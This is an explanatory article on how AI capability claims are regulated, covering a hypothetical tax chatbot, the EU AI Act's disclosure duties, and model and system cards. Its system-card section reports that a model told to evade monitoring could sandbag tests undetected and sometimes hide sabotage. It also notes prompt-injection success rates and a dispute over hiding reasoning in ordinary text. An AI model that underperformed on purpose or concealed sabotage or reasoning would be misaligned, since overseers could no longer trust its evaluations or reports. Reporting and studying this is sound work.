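# Regulating What Companies Tell Users About AI Capabilities and Limitations

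## The parties, the claims and the three kinds of rule

A capability claim is any statement, name, demonstration or test score that a company uses to tell buyers what its artificial intelligence (AI) product can do. Examples include an accuracy figure in an advertisement and a product name that suggests expertise. Buyers can rarely check these claims. People ask a chatbot a tax question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell a wrong reply from a right one.

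Several kinds of rule apply to these claims. Some laws, above all the European Union's AI Act, require companies to document and disclose certain facts before a product goes on sale. Consumer law in the United States and Europe makes companies liable for misleading people. AI developers also publish, largely by choice, model cards that list a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. These rules overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, partly because several companies usually stand between a model's developer and the person who relies on it.

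### A tax chatbot

In an invented case, Firm A makes a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on. Firm B uses the model to build a tax-help chatbot, which it advertises as "98% accurate". That figure comes from simple test questions. The chatbot answers 80% of ordinary customers' questions correctly. A bank puts the chatbot on its website, and one of the bank's customers loses money by following a wrong answer.

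The advertisement implies 2 wrong answers in 100, but customers get 20, ten times as many. If errors are independent, a customer who asks five questions would have about a 90% chance of getting five right answers at the advertised accuracy (0.98⁵). The actual chance is about 33% (0.80⁵).

A similar real case arose in April 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint against Workado, a company selling a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado had advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, and according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the claim covered all types of AI-generated text. In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the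 allegations.

### Who knows about the errors

The AI Act defines terms for the companies involved, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces its definitions as they stood in July 2026. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition of deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it does not cover the bank's customer. The customer is the user, the person who relies on the output.

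| Party | Role | What it can know about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Provider of the model | Scores on general tests, but little about tax questions |
| Firm B | Provider of the chatbot | Its own test results and, if it looks, customers' real questions |
| The bank | Deployer | Whatever Firm B discloses, plus complaints |
| The customer | User | The advertisement and the answers |

The Act defines "instructions for use" as the information a provider writes to inform the deployer. That definition does not cover whether the bank passes any of this information on to its customers.

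Real chains are often longer. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarises doctors' visits, for which one organisation trains the language model, a second adapts it, and two hospitals supply the data. The paper draws such chains as graphs, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow to whatever someone makes from it. A company typically knows the models and datasets one step back from its own product and may know nothing of the rest. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) called this limit the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as limited sight beyond one's contractual partners. The bank, for example, has a contract with Firm B but may not know which model the chatbot runs on.

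*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the organisation that has to manage it. A supplier may withhold the knowledge, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to a model, can create this third kind of risk. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own, and deployers and users will often be unaware of them. If Firm A tells the model to keep answers short and Firm B tells it to sound confident, customers may get brief, confident tax advice that omits the exceptions, though neither firm intended that.

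Hopkins and colleagues also showed, in theory and in experiments, that explanations of an AI decision become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. They didn't study accuracy figures, but these can also lose their conditions along the way. For example, "98% on simple test questions" in an engineer's notes can become "98% accurate" in the brochure that the bank reads.

Firm B does not know the 80% figure, but it could find out fairly cheaply by having a tax adviser mark the answers to a few hundred real questions. Nobody else in the chain is as well placed to do this.

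### Four ways to mislead

A company can mislead people about what its AI system can do with an express claim, an implied claim or silence, and the system can also make false statements about itself. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes several real examples and sorts 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems by cause. One category, communication failures, covers cases where sellers overstate or misdescribe what a product does.

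An express claim states the capability outright. The start-up ScaleFactor sold software that it said could replace accountants for small businesses, but according to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. A claim based on a real test can also be wrong. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its machine translation from Chinese to English was as accurate as human translation. When outside researchers compared whole documents instead of isolated sentences, and used expert translators as the standard, they no longer found parity.

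An implied claim is one that the buyer infers. If Firm B named its product "Certified Tax Adviser", customers would probably assume it met a professional standard, even if the advertisement never said so. Design can also imply a claim. A calculator-style display with figures to the penny suggests that the figures were calculated, when a language model may only have produced plausible digits.

A company misleads users when it fails to tell them a fact that would have changed how they used or chose the product, even if it is written down somewhere. Amazon sold its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police forces. The American Civil Liberties Union used the service at its default setting to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95% or 99%. But Raji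 and colleagues found that Amazon's own sales material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the level was in manuals that police users did not read.

The remaining way is for the AI system to make the claim itself. Suppose the bank's customer asks the chatbot whether it checks its answers against current tax law, and the chatbot replies that it does, although it has no access to the law. This is a hallucination about the product itself, where a hallucination is false or invented output that an AI system presents as fact. Nobody at Firm B wrote or approved the reply, and the next customer may get a different one. But the customer reads it while deciding whether to rely on the chatbot's answer, and may have forgotten any advertisement by then.

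A phrase can be literally true and still mislead, both by what it implies and by what it leaves out. Firm B's "98% accurate" is an express claim, and the firm did measure 98%. But the phrase also implies that the figure holds for the questions customers ask, and it leaves out where the figure came from.

### Why an honest figure is hard to give

An AI system's accuracy depends on the questions it is asked, so the same chatbot can have several correct accuracy figures at once. If 40% of customers' questions are as easy as those in Firm B's test, and the chatbot answers 98% of the easy questions and 68% of the harder ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 80% (0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68 = 80).

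The wording of questions also affects a model's score. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took problems from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and reworded each one about twenty times on average without changing the correct answer. They tested eight fairly small open models on these problems. One of the models, Phi-4, scored 93.4% on school mathematics in the original wording, but 38.2% when a problem counted only if the model got every version right.

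That drop is less severe than it sounds. A model that answers each of twenty versions correctly 95% of the time will get all twenty right only 36% of the time, if its errors fall at random. The lower figure therefore measures consistency, and the average customer would see much higher accuracy. But it does show that two people with the same problem can get different answers because they phrased it differently.

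Bigger commercial models have this weakness too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, split words and stray spaces to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging of these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 percentage points on average and GPT-5's by about 9.3. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better. Across all the models tested, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, which is a problem for any company that advertises its model as better than a rival's.

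Some groups of users get worse results than others. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that prompts in less fluent English got lower-quality answers. A one-point rise in any one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, improved the answer by only 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. A language model wrote the less fluent prompts and another graded the answers, so the size of the effect among real people is uncertain.

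Expertise probably matters more than fluency for a tax chatbot. Experts write the questions in legal benchmarks, putting the relevant facts in order and removing the rest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that benchmark scores are therefore an upper bound, and that people without a lawyer will get worse performance. A taxpayer who doesn't know that a second job matters will not mention it, but a good adviser would ask. The paper cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which language models assumed the missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time and went on to answer.

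The clearest measurement of this gap comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and, separately, to 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom had one of the models to help them. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better follow-up questions. But part of the problem was that people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information.

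Firm B's claim can also become false over time without anyone at Firm B changing the product. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how companies that host models change them, along with their safety policies and serving infrastructure, while the interface that other firms' software uses stays the same. Faults can be introduced the same way. Anthropic reported that three bugs degraded its model Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Sometimes the provider substitutes a different model altogether. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that an auditor may keep using the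 old name while nothing in the responses reveals the switch.

These difficulties rule out little besides a single, permanent accuracy figure. Firm B could still advertise that the chatbot correctly answered 98% of simple test questions and 80% of customers' own questions, and include the month of the test and the version of the model. This claim would be less catchy and would probably sell fewer chatbots.

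### Three kinds of rule

For years, debate about AI policy paid little attention to whether the products worked. Raji and colleagues called this the functionality assumption. Audits of hiring software, for example, checked whether it selected enough people from each protected group but rarely tested whether it could pick good employees. They argued that functionality should be checked first, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Their cases came from a database of reported incidents, so they show how AI products fail but not how often. AI has also become far more capable since 2022. Their narrower point about sales claims has held up better. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced their list of failures and warned that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

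The AI Act imposes duties before sale. Providers must prepare and hand over information as a condition of putting certain products on the EU market, and national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce this. The Act's most detailed requirements concern high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start at 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Advertising also matters under the Act, because it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is determined partly from promotional and sales materials. If Firm B advertises help for ordinary taxpayers, its system's performance should arguably be tested on their questions.

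Liability for misleading people applies once a company has made a claim, and it covers a tax chatbot like any other product. The FTC enforces it in the United States, and national authorities and courts do so in Europe. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It announced a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless the company has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The weakness of this liability is that customers may have relied on a claim for months before an authority or court acts. Complying with the AI Act is not in itself a defence, because the Act expressly leaves EU consumer law in place.

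Under voluntary publication, a developer may release a model card, or a longer system card that covers a finished product and its safety tests, and it mostly chooses which results to include. Only outside researchers, journalists and business customers check these cards. Firm A's card might help Firm B's engineers choose a model, but the bank's customer will almost certainly never open it. Although publication is voluntary, a card is a company's public statement about its own product, so if it misleads buyers, consumer law may apply to it as it would to an advertisement.

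## What the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose

The AI Act contains no general duty to tell people how well an AI system works. Its narrower disclosure duties require companies to inform an authority, another company in the supply chain, or the person interacting with the system, depending on the duty. For example, the EU's AI Office can ask a model's provider for test results. A customer using a bank's tax chatbot has a right to know that it is an AI system, but is entitled to little other information.

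### Recipients and dates

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, a week before many of the rules were due to start. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* records. These are the main disclosure duties with their current dates:

| Information | Who must give it | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
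| Model documentation | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Companies that build on the model, and authorities on request | 2 August 2025 |
| Summary of training content | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| Notice that a system is AI | Provider of the system | Anyone who interacts with it | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Provider of the system | Anyone with software that detects the marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
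| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | The deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The duties on model providers have applied longest, but the power to fine providers started a year later, on 2 August 2026, under the amended Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Providers of high-risk systems gained the most from the amendment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* lists the new dates, which give them 16 extra months for listed uses such as hiring and an extra year for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation at national level. The standards are supposed to turn broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests that a company can run.

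Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore use a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the instructions that the Act requires for newer ones.

### Instructions for high-risk systems

The fullest description of a system's limits belongs in its instructions for use. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what such a company will have to tell employers. The main items are:

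- the purpose of the software, such as ranking applicants for office jobs
- its level of accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, such as badly scanned CVs
- circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse, such as rejecting everyone outside the top ten unread
- "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups of people
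- how staff can interpret and oversee its output
- any changes to the software that the company planned in advance, and the maintenance and updates it needs

The accuracy item refers to Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. The choice of metric therefore matters. If 5 in 100 borrowers default, a credit-scoring system that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate but useless, because it catches none of the defaulters. A lender also needs to know what share of defaulters the system catches.

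If Article 13 applied to tax chatbots, Firm B's "98% accurate" would not satisfy it. The provider has to state the accuracy it found in testing, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and the circumstances that affect it. Firm B would therefore have to warn the bank that the chatbot is less accurate on customers' own questions. It could not easily excuse leaving this out by saying it didn't know, because the article covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones.

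The item on particular groups is weaker. The article does not explain when it is "appropriate" to report performance for groups such as older applicants or people who write in a second language. The provider decides first, and an authority may disagree much later. A provider that has never tested its software on a group also has nothing to report about that group, which may be to the provider's advantage.

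All this information goes to the employer, and the applicant gets less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on a system in one of the listed uses. An applicant might therefore find out why the software ranked her low, but neither right entitles her to the software's error rate, which would help her judge whether to contest the ranking.

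### How advertising can change a system's legal class

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Sales materials count as evidence of that purpose, alongside the instructions and technical documentation, under Article 3(12) as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If sales materials didn't count, a company could write narrow instructions for the authorities while advertising broader uses to customers.

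Suppose Firm B tells banks on its sales page that the chatbot can also "spot which customers are safe to lend to". It has advertised credit scoring, which is a listed high-risk use. Firm B may therefore have taken on all the high-risk duties, including those in Article 13, without changing the software. A line in the manual such as "not for lending decisions" might not remove those duties, because the Act's definition of intended purpose does not rank the manual above the sales page. How an authority would resolve such a conflict is uncertain.

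A company's description of its AI can also affect whether AI inside a regulated product is classed as high-risk, because that depends partly on whether the AI is a safety component. The amended definition covers AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the amending regulation, this excludes AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. For example, a boiler maker describes a safety function if it advertises its AI as preventing gas leaks, but not if it advertises lower heating bills. The definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so it would include the bill-saving software if a fault in it could cause a leak, however the maker advertised it.

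These definitions discourage companies from overselling, because bolder claims can bring stricter duties, but they also encourage vagueness. For example, a company that advertises "insights for your lending team" suggests credit scoring to a banker without quite claiming it, and an authority would have to prove what the phrase meant.

### Documentation for general-purpose AI models

Firm A provides a general-purpose AI model, so its duties come from Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four:

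- to keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- to give information to companies that build AI systems on the model
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content it used to train the model

Only the training summary has to be public. A newspaper may be able to learn from it whether the developer used its articles, but the summary does not cover how often the model makes mistakes.

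Annex XI sets the minimum content of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII does the same for companies like Firm B. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, Firm B should be informed because such companies need a good understanding of a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties. Article 53 requires Firm A's information to give Firm B "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

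The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), input formats, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not include test scores or error rates. Firm A might argue that supplying everything on the list fulfils its duty. I think Firm B has the better argument, because the good understanding and the list are separate requirements in Article 53, and I doubt a company could understand a model's limitations without some information about its errors.

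The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) turned the two annexes into a Model Documentation Form. Boxes on the form show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. For example, the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while Firm B gets only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Firm B also gets a description of the model's intended uses, for which the form recommends 200 words, but not the provider's reasons for its main design choices in training. The sections on the model's properties, uses and training process have no field for how often the model is wrong.

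The code's other commitments may help Firm B more than the form does. A provider that signs the code agrees to answer further requests from companies like Firm B if they need the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It has to reply within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, though it can protect its trade secrets. Firm B could ask how the model performs on tax questions, though Firm A might reply that it has never checked. Signatories also agree to update the documentation when the model changes and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. If the chatbot's answers got worse after an update to Firm A's model, Firm B could at least compare the documentation for the two versions.

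Little of this reaches the public. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation, and recipients must respect its confidentiality. Firm B can publish its own test results, but it can't simply forward Firm A's file to the bank's customers.

Many open models are exempt from both documentation duties. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. Models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, do not qualify. If Firm B builds on an exempt model, it may have only the information the developer chose to publish, but it can, like anyone else, download the model and test it as much as it likes.

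### Notices that a system is AI

Article 50 is the part of the Act that requires disclosure to the bank's customer. Firm B, as the chatbot's provider, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system no later than the start of the conversation. The European Commission explains what this involves in non-binding guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow the guidelines.

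They are fairly strict about form. Firm B can't put the notice only in its terms and conditions, just call the chatbot an "assistant", or rely on a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI". It also can't argue that everybody knows bank chatbots are AI. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI, but the Commission would limit this to cases with almost no doubt. It also rules out the exception for systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who may be less likely to notice.

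One clear notice at the start is usually enough. In riskier settings, the Commission expects reminders as well. Its examples include financial advice and legal assistance, which surely cover tax help. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system whenever a customer asks. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

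The notice only has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, even though, according to the guidelines, it exists to help them make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and "calibrate their trust". Firm B, whose chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a rival whose chatbot is right 99% of the time could both comply using exactly the same words. If customers expect any AI chatbot to be right 90% of the time, the notice would lead them to trust Firm B's chatbot too much and the rival's too little.

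The notice still has some value, because a customer who thought a human tax adviser was typing the answers might rely on them more or assume that the adviser would be answerable for a mistake. One passage in the guidelines comes a little closer to addressing reliability by rejecting "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) as a notice when the provider does not explain what the system does or what that means for the user. A provider could still meet this standard without mentioning errors.

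Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. For systems that were on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December 2026. The marks help people trace where content came from, but they don't show whether the content, such as a tax answer, is correct.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that spell-checking doesn't count as review. The label therefore gives readers a hint that nobody checked the substance. Customers get no such hint about a chatbot's private replies, because those are not published text.

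### Training for staff

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has also required providers and deployers to address the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, but not that of customers. The original text required companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy. The version in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy requires only "measures to support the development" of literacy and specifies that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

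The European Union said it made the change partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies, and argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The harm to users is hard to estimate. A bank employee who knows that language models invent plausible figures might insist on testing a chatbot properly before putting it online. Under the new wording, a bank that offered a short online course could probably claim to have complied, even if the people who chose its chatbot remembered none of the course.

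### Enforcement and fines

Different authorities would supervise the companies behind the tax chatbot. The AI Office would oversee Firm A's model, and a national market surveillance authority, a type of body that also checks the safety of other products, would oversee Firm B's chatbot. If Firm A sold a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office would oversee that too. The AI Office also oversees AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

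The ceilings for fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including Article 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose AI model providers | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two amounts, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for leaving out the AI notice. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

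The fine for misleading information applies to false or incomplete answers to authorities that ask for information. It does not cover what a company tells its customers, such as the 98% claim. The customer can complain to the market surveillance authority if she was never told that the chatbot was AI. If her only complaint is that its answers were wrong, she will have trouble naming a duty in the Act that Firm B has broken.

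### What the customer may never learn

Answering taxpayers' questions is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 13 very probably does not cover the tax chatbot. Firm B therefore owes the bank no statement of accuracy under the Act, though the bank could require one in the contract. Firm A owes Firm B documentation about the model, which is unlikely to mention tax. As a result, nobody in the chain has a duty under the Act to measure the 80% figure or disclose it.

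The customer may also never learn which model the chatbot runs on, when that model last changed, whether the chatbot can look up current tax law, or that the 98% figure came from simple test questions. Firm A, Firm B and the bank could all withhold these facts and still comply with the AI Act, though consumer law may require them to disclose some of them.

There is a reasonable case for giving less information to people further down the chain. Firm B's engineers may need a parameter count that is useless to a taxpayer. Companies will also tell an authority things in confidence that they would never publish where rivals could read them. Each extra notice makes people more likely to ignore them all, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness" in its guidelines. And the deployer can often judge better than the provider what its customers need to know, because it knows what they use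 the system for.

But that arrangement protects users only if somebody passes the important facts on to them, and the bank has a reason not to. Customers who learned that one in five of the chatbot's answers was wrong would phone the bank's staff instead, and the bank probably wanted a chatbot to save on those calls. If a customer follows a wrong answer, she is the one who loses money. Journalists and consumer groups, who might otherwise check the product for her, have no right to the documentation either.

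The Act's risk classes sort systems by type of use, not by how much harm a particular mistake does. Software that helps decide on a small loan is high-risk, while a chatbot whose bad advice leads to a large tax penalty is not. Any workable law has to draw such lines somewhere, and applying Article 13 to every chatbot would burden many harmless ones. Still, the high-risk class leaves out a good deal of advice that people act on.

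Requiring every chatbot to display an accuracy figure would not be a good remedy. Firm B would display 98%, and customers might trust the number more because the law required it. To prevent this, the EU would have to specify a test for each kind of advice, and it is already late with the standards for high-risk systems.

A duty to describe known weaknesses would be easier to meet. Firm B could tell customers in one sentence that its chatbot often makes mistakes when someone has two jobs or income from abroad. That would reveal no trade secret, and a taxpayer with two jobs would know to ask someone else. Article 13 already requires this kind of statement for high-risk systems. The EU could require a shorter version in settings where the Commission, in its guidelines, already expects repeated AI notices, such as financial advice and legal assistance.

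## Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by nine researchers, eight of them at Google, suggested that anyone who releases a model should publish a one- or two-page record with it, called a model card. This is close to a short public statement of a system's known weaknesses. The name caught on, and US officials use it for a rule on health software. But the documents that the largest developers publish today are much longer, deal largely with dangers such as cyberattacks, and are less helpful to someone who wants to know how often the answers are wrong.

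### The original proposal

The proposed card has nine parts. The examples below come from an imaginary card for Firm B's tax chatbot.

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, licence | Version 2, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Personal tax returns, not company accounts |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change performance | Self-employment, income from abroad |
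| Metrics | What the developer measured, and why | Share of answers that a tax adviser marks as correct |
| Evaluation data | Where the test questions came from | 500 questions from real customers |
| Training data | As much as the developer can share | Official tax guidance up to 2025 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | 85% for employees, 35% for self-employed people |
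| Ethical considerations | Possible harms, and what the developer did about them | Penalties for incorrect returns |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice | No tests on inheritance tax |

Results by group matter because a good average can hide bad results for some people. If employees ask 90% of the chatbot's questions and self-employed people the other 10%, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of 80% (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80). A self-employed customer who sees only the average would expect four right answers in five, but would get about one in three.

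Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that older industries were slow to test how their products affected different groups of people. Crash testers, for example, began using dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

The paper also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups, and uses a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Black women accused General Motors of discrimination and lost, because the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men, so separate figures for sex and race would not have revealed the problem.

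Conditions can affect a model's performance as much as demographic group does. A face detector may do worse in dim light, and Thakur and colleagues found that small changes in wording can lower a language model's score.

Mitchell and colleagues tried out the format by writing a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. That would matter to a company sorting photographs of pensioners.

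"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, lists engineers, policymakers and organisations deciding whether to adopt a model among the intended readers. It also says that people affected by a model might use a card "to pursue remedies". But it says cards are unlikely to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term, because a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. It recommends outside audits as well.

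### What a system card tells its readers

A chatbot's behaviour depends on its model and on the filters, instructions and monitoring that companies add. Large developers therefore publish system cards for whole products. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so Mythos's score on those tasks would not describe what a Fable user gets.

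OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, discloses that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The card also reports failures that an advertisement would leave out. OpenAI found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

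Some of the results would help a company like Firm B. One is for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. About 2 attacks in 1,000 still succeeded, so Firm B would be unwise to let the chatbot open customers' files and change their bank details without further protection.

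Other figures are easy to misread. OpenAI built several safety tests from difficult cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and ran them without the safeguards used in the finished product. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The tests can show whether a new model is better than an old one, but customers cannot use them to estimate how often the product will fail.

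Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a brief warning to it that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable across settings. These tests check whether the model stays within the limits people set for it. Someone would have to test the model on a bank's website, for example, to learn whether it is reliable there.

On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice. But a firm that had copied the original scores into a brochure would have been advertising wrong numbers for up to 19 days, and perhaps much longer if nobody there read the log.

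The card lists separate results for users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. This resembles the reporting by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but the figures measure how safely the model responds to teenagers, not how accurately.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) indicates its priorities, with long sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. These are serious matters that a government would want to know about, but they have little to do with a user's tax question.

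Outside experts read system cards closely. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the model go beyond the evidence, including one about whether it can hide reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI reports in the card that it saw no evidence of such hiding, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That inference is a judgement that another expert could reject, but a reader without technical training would struggle to distinguish it from the test result.

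Even experts skip parts of these cards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that much of the card had to be there "in case something goes wrong" and looked as expected, so he tried to leave that material out.

### How complete the documents are

In an early survey from 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which users need most, were among those they most often left empty. The sample included many hobbyists and students, so the results are weak evidence about large companies.

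*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised scores by about 10 points on average.

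The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results on testing are the most relevant to capability claims:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
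| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between its training data and the capability tests | 0 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on the first. If a model's training data included the test questions, the model may be repeating memorized answers. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

Wan and colleagues argue that the gap between the first and third rows exists because good capability scores help sell a model, while reports of its risks may invite lawsuits.

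The average was 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the change as a decline in transparency. Transparency may have declined, but the two scores are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also deliberately made several indicators stricter and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Individual companies provide better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

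The index measures how much a company discloses, not how good its product is, so a buyer shouldn't choose a model by its developer's total score either. Publishing capability results earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart, and a company could score 95 while selling a model that is bad at tax.

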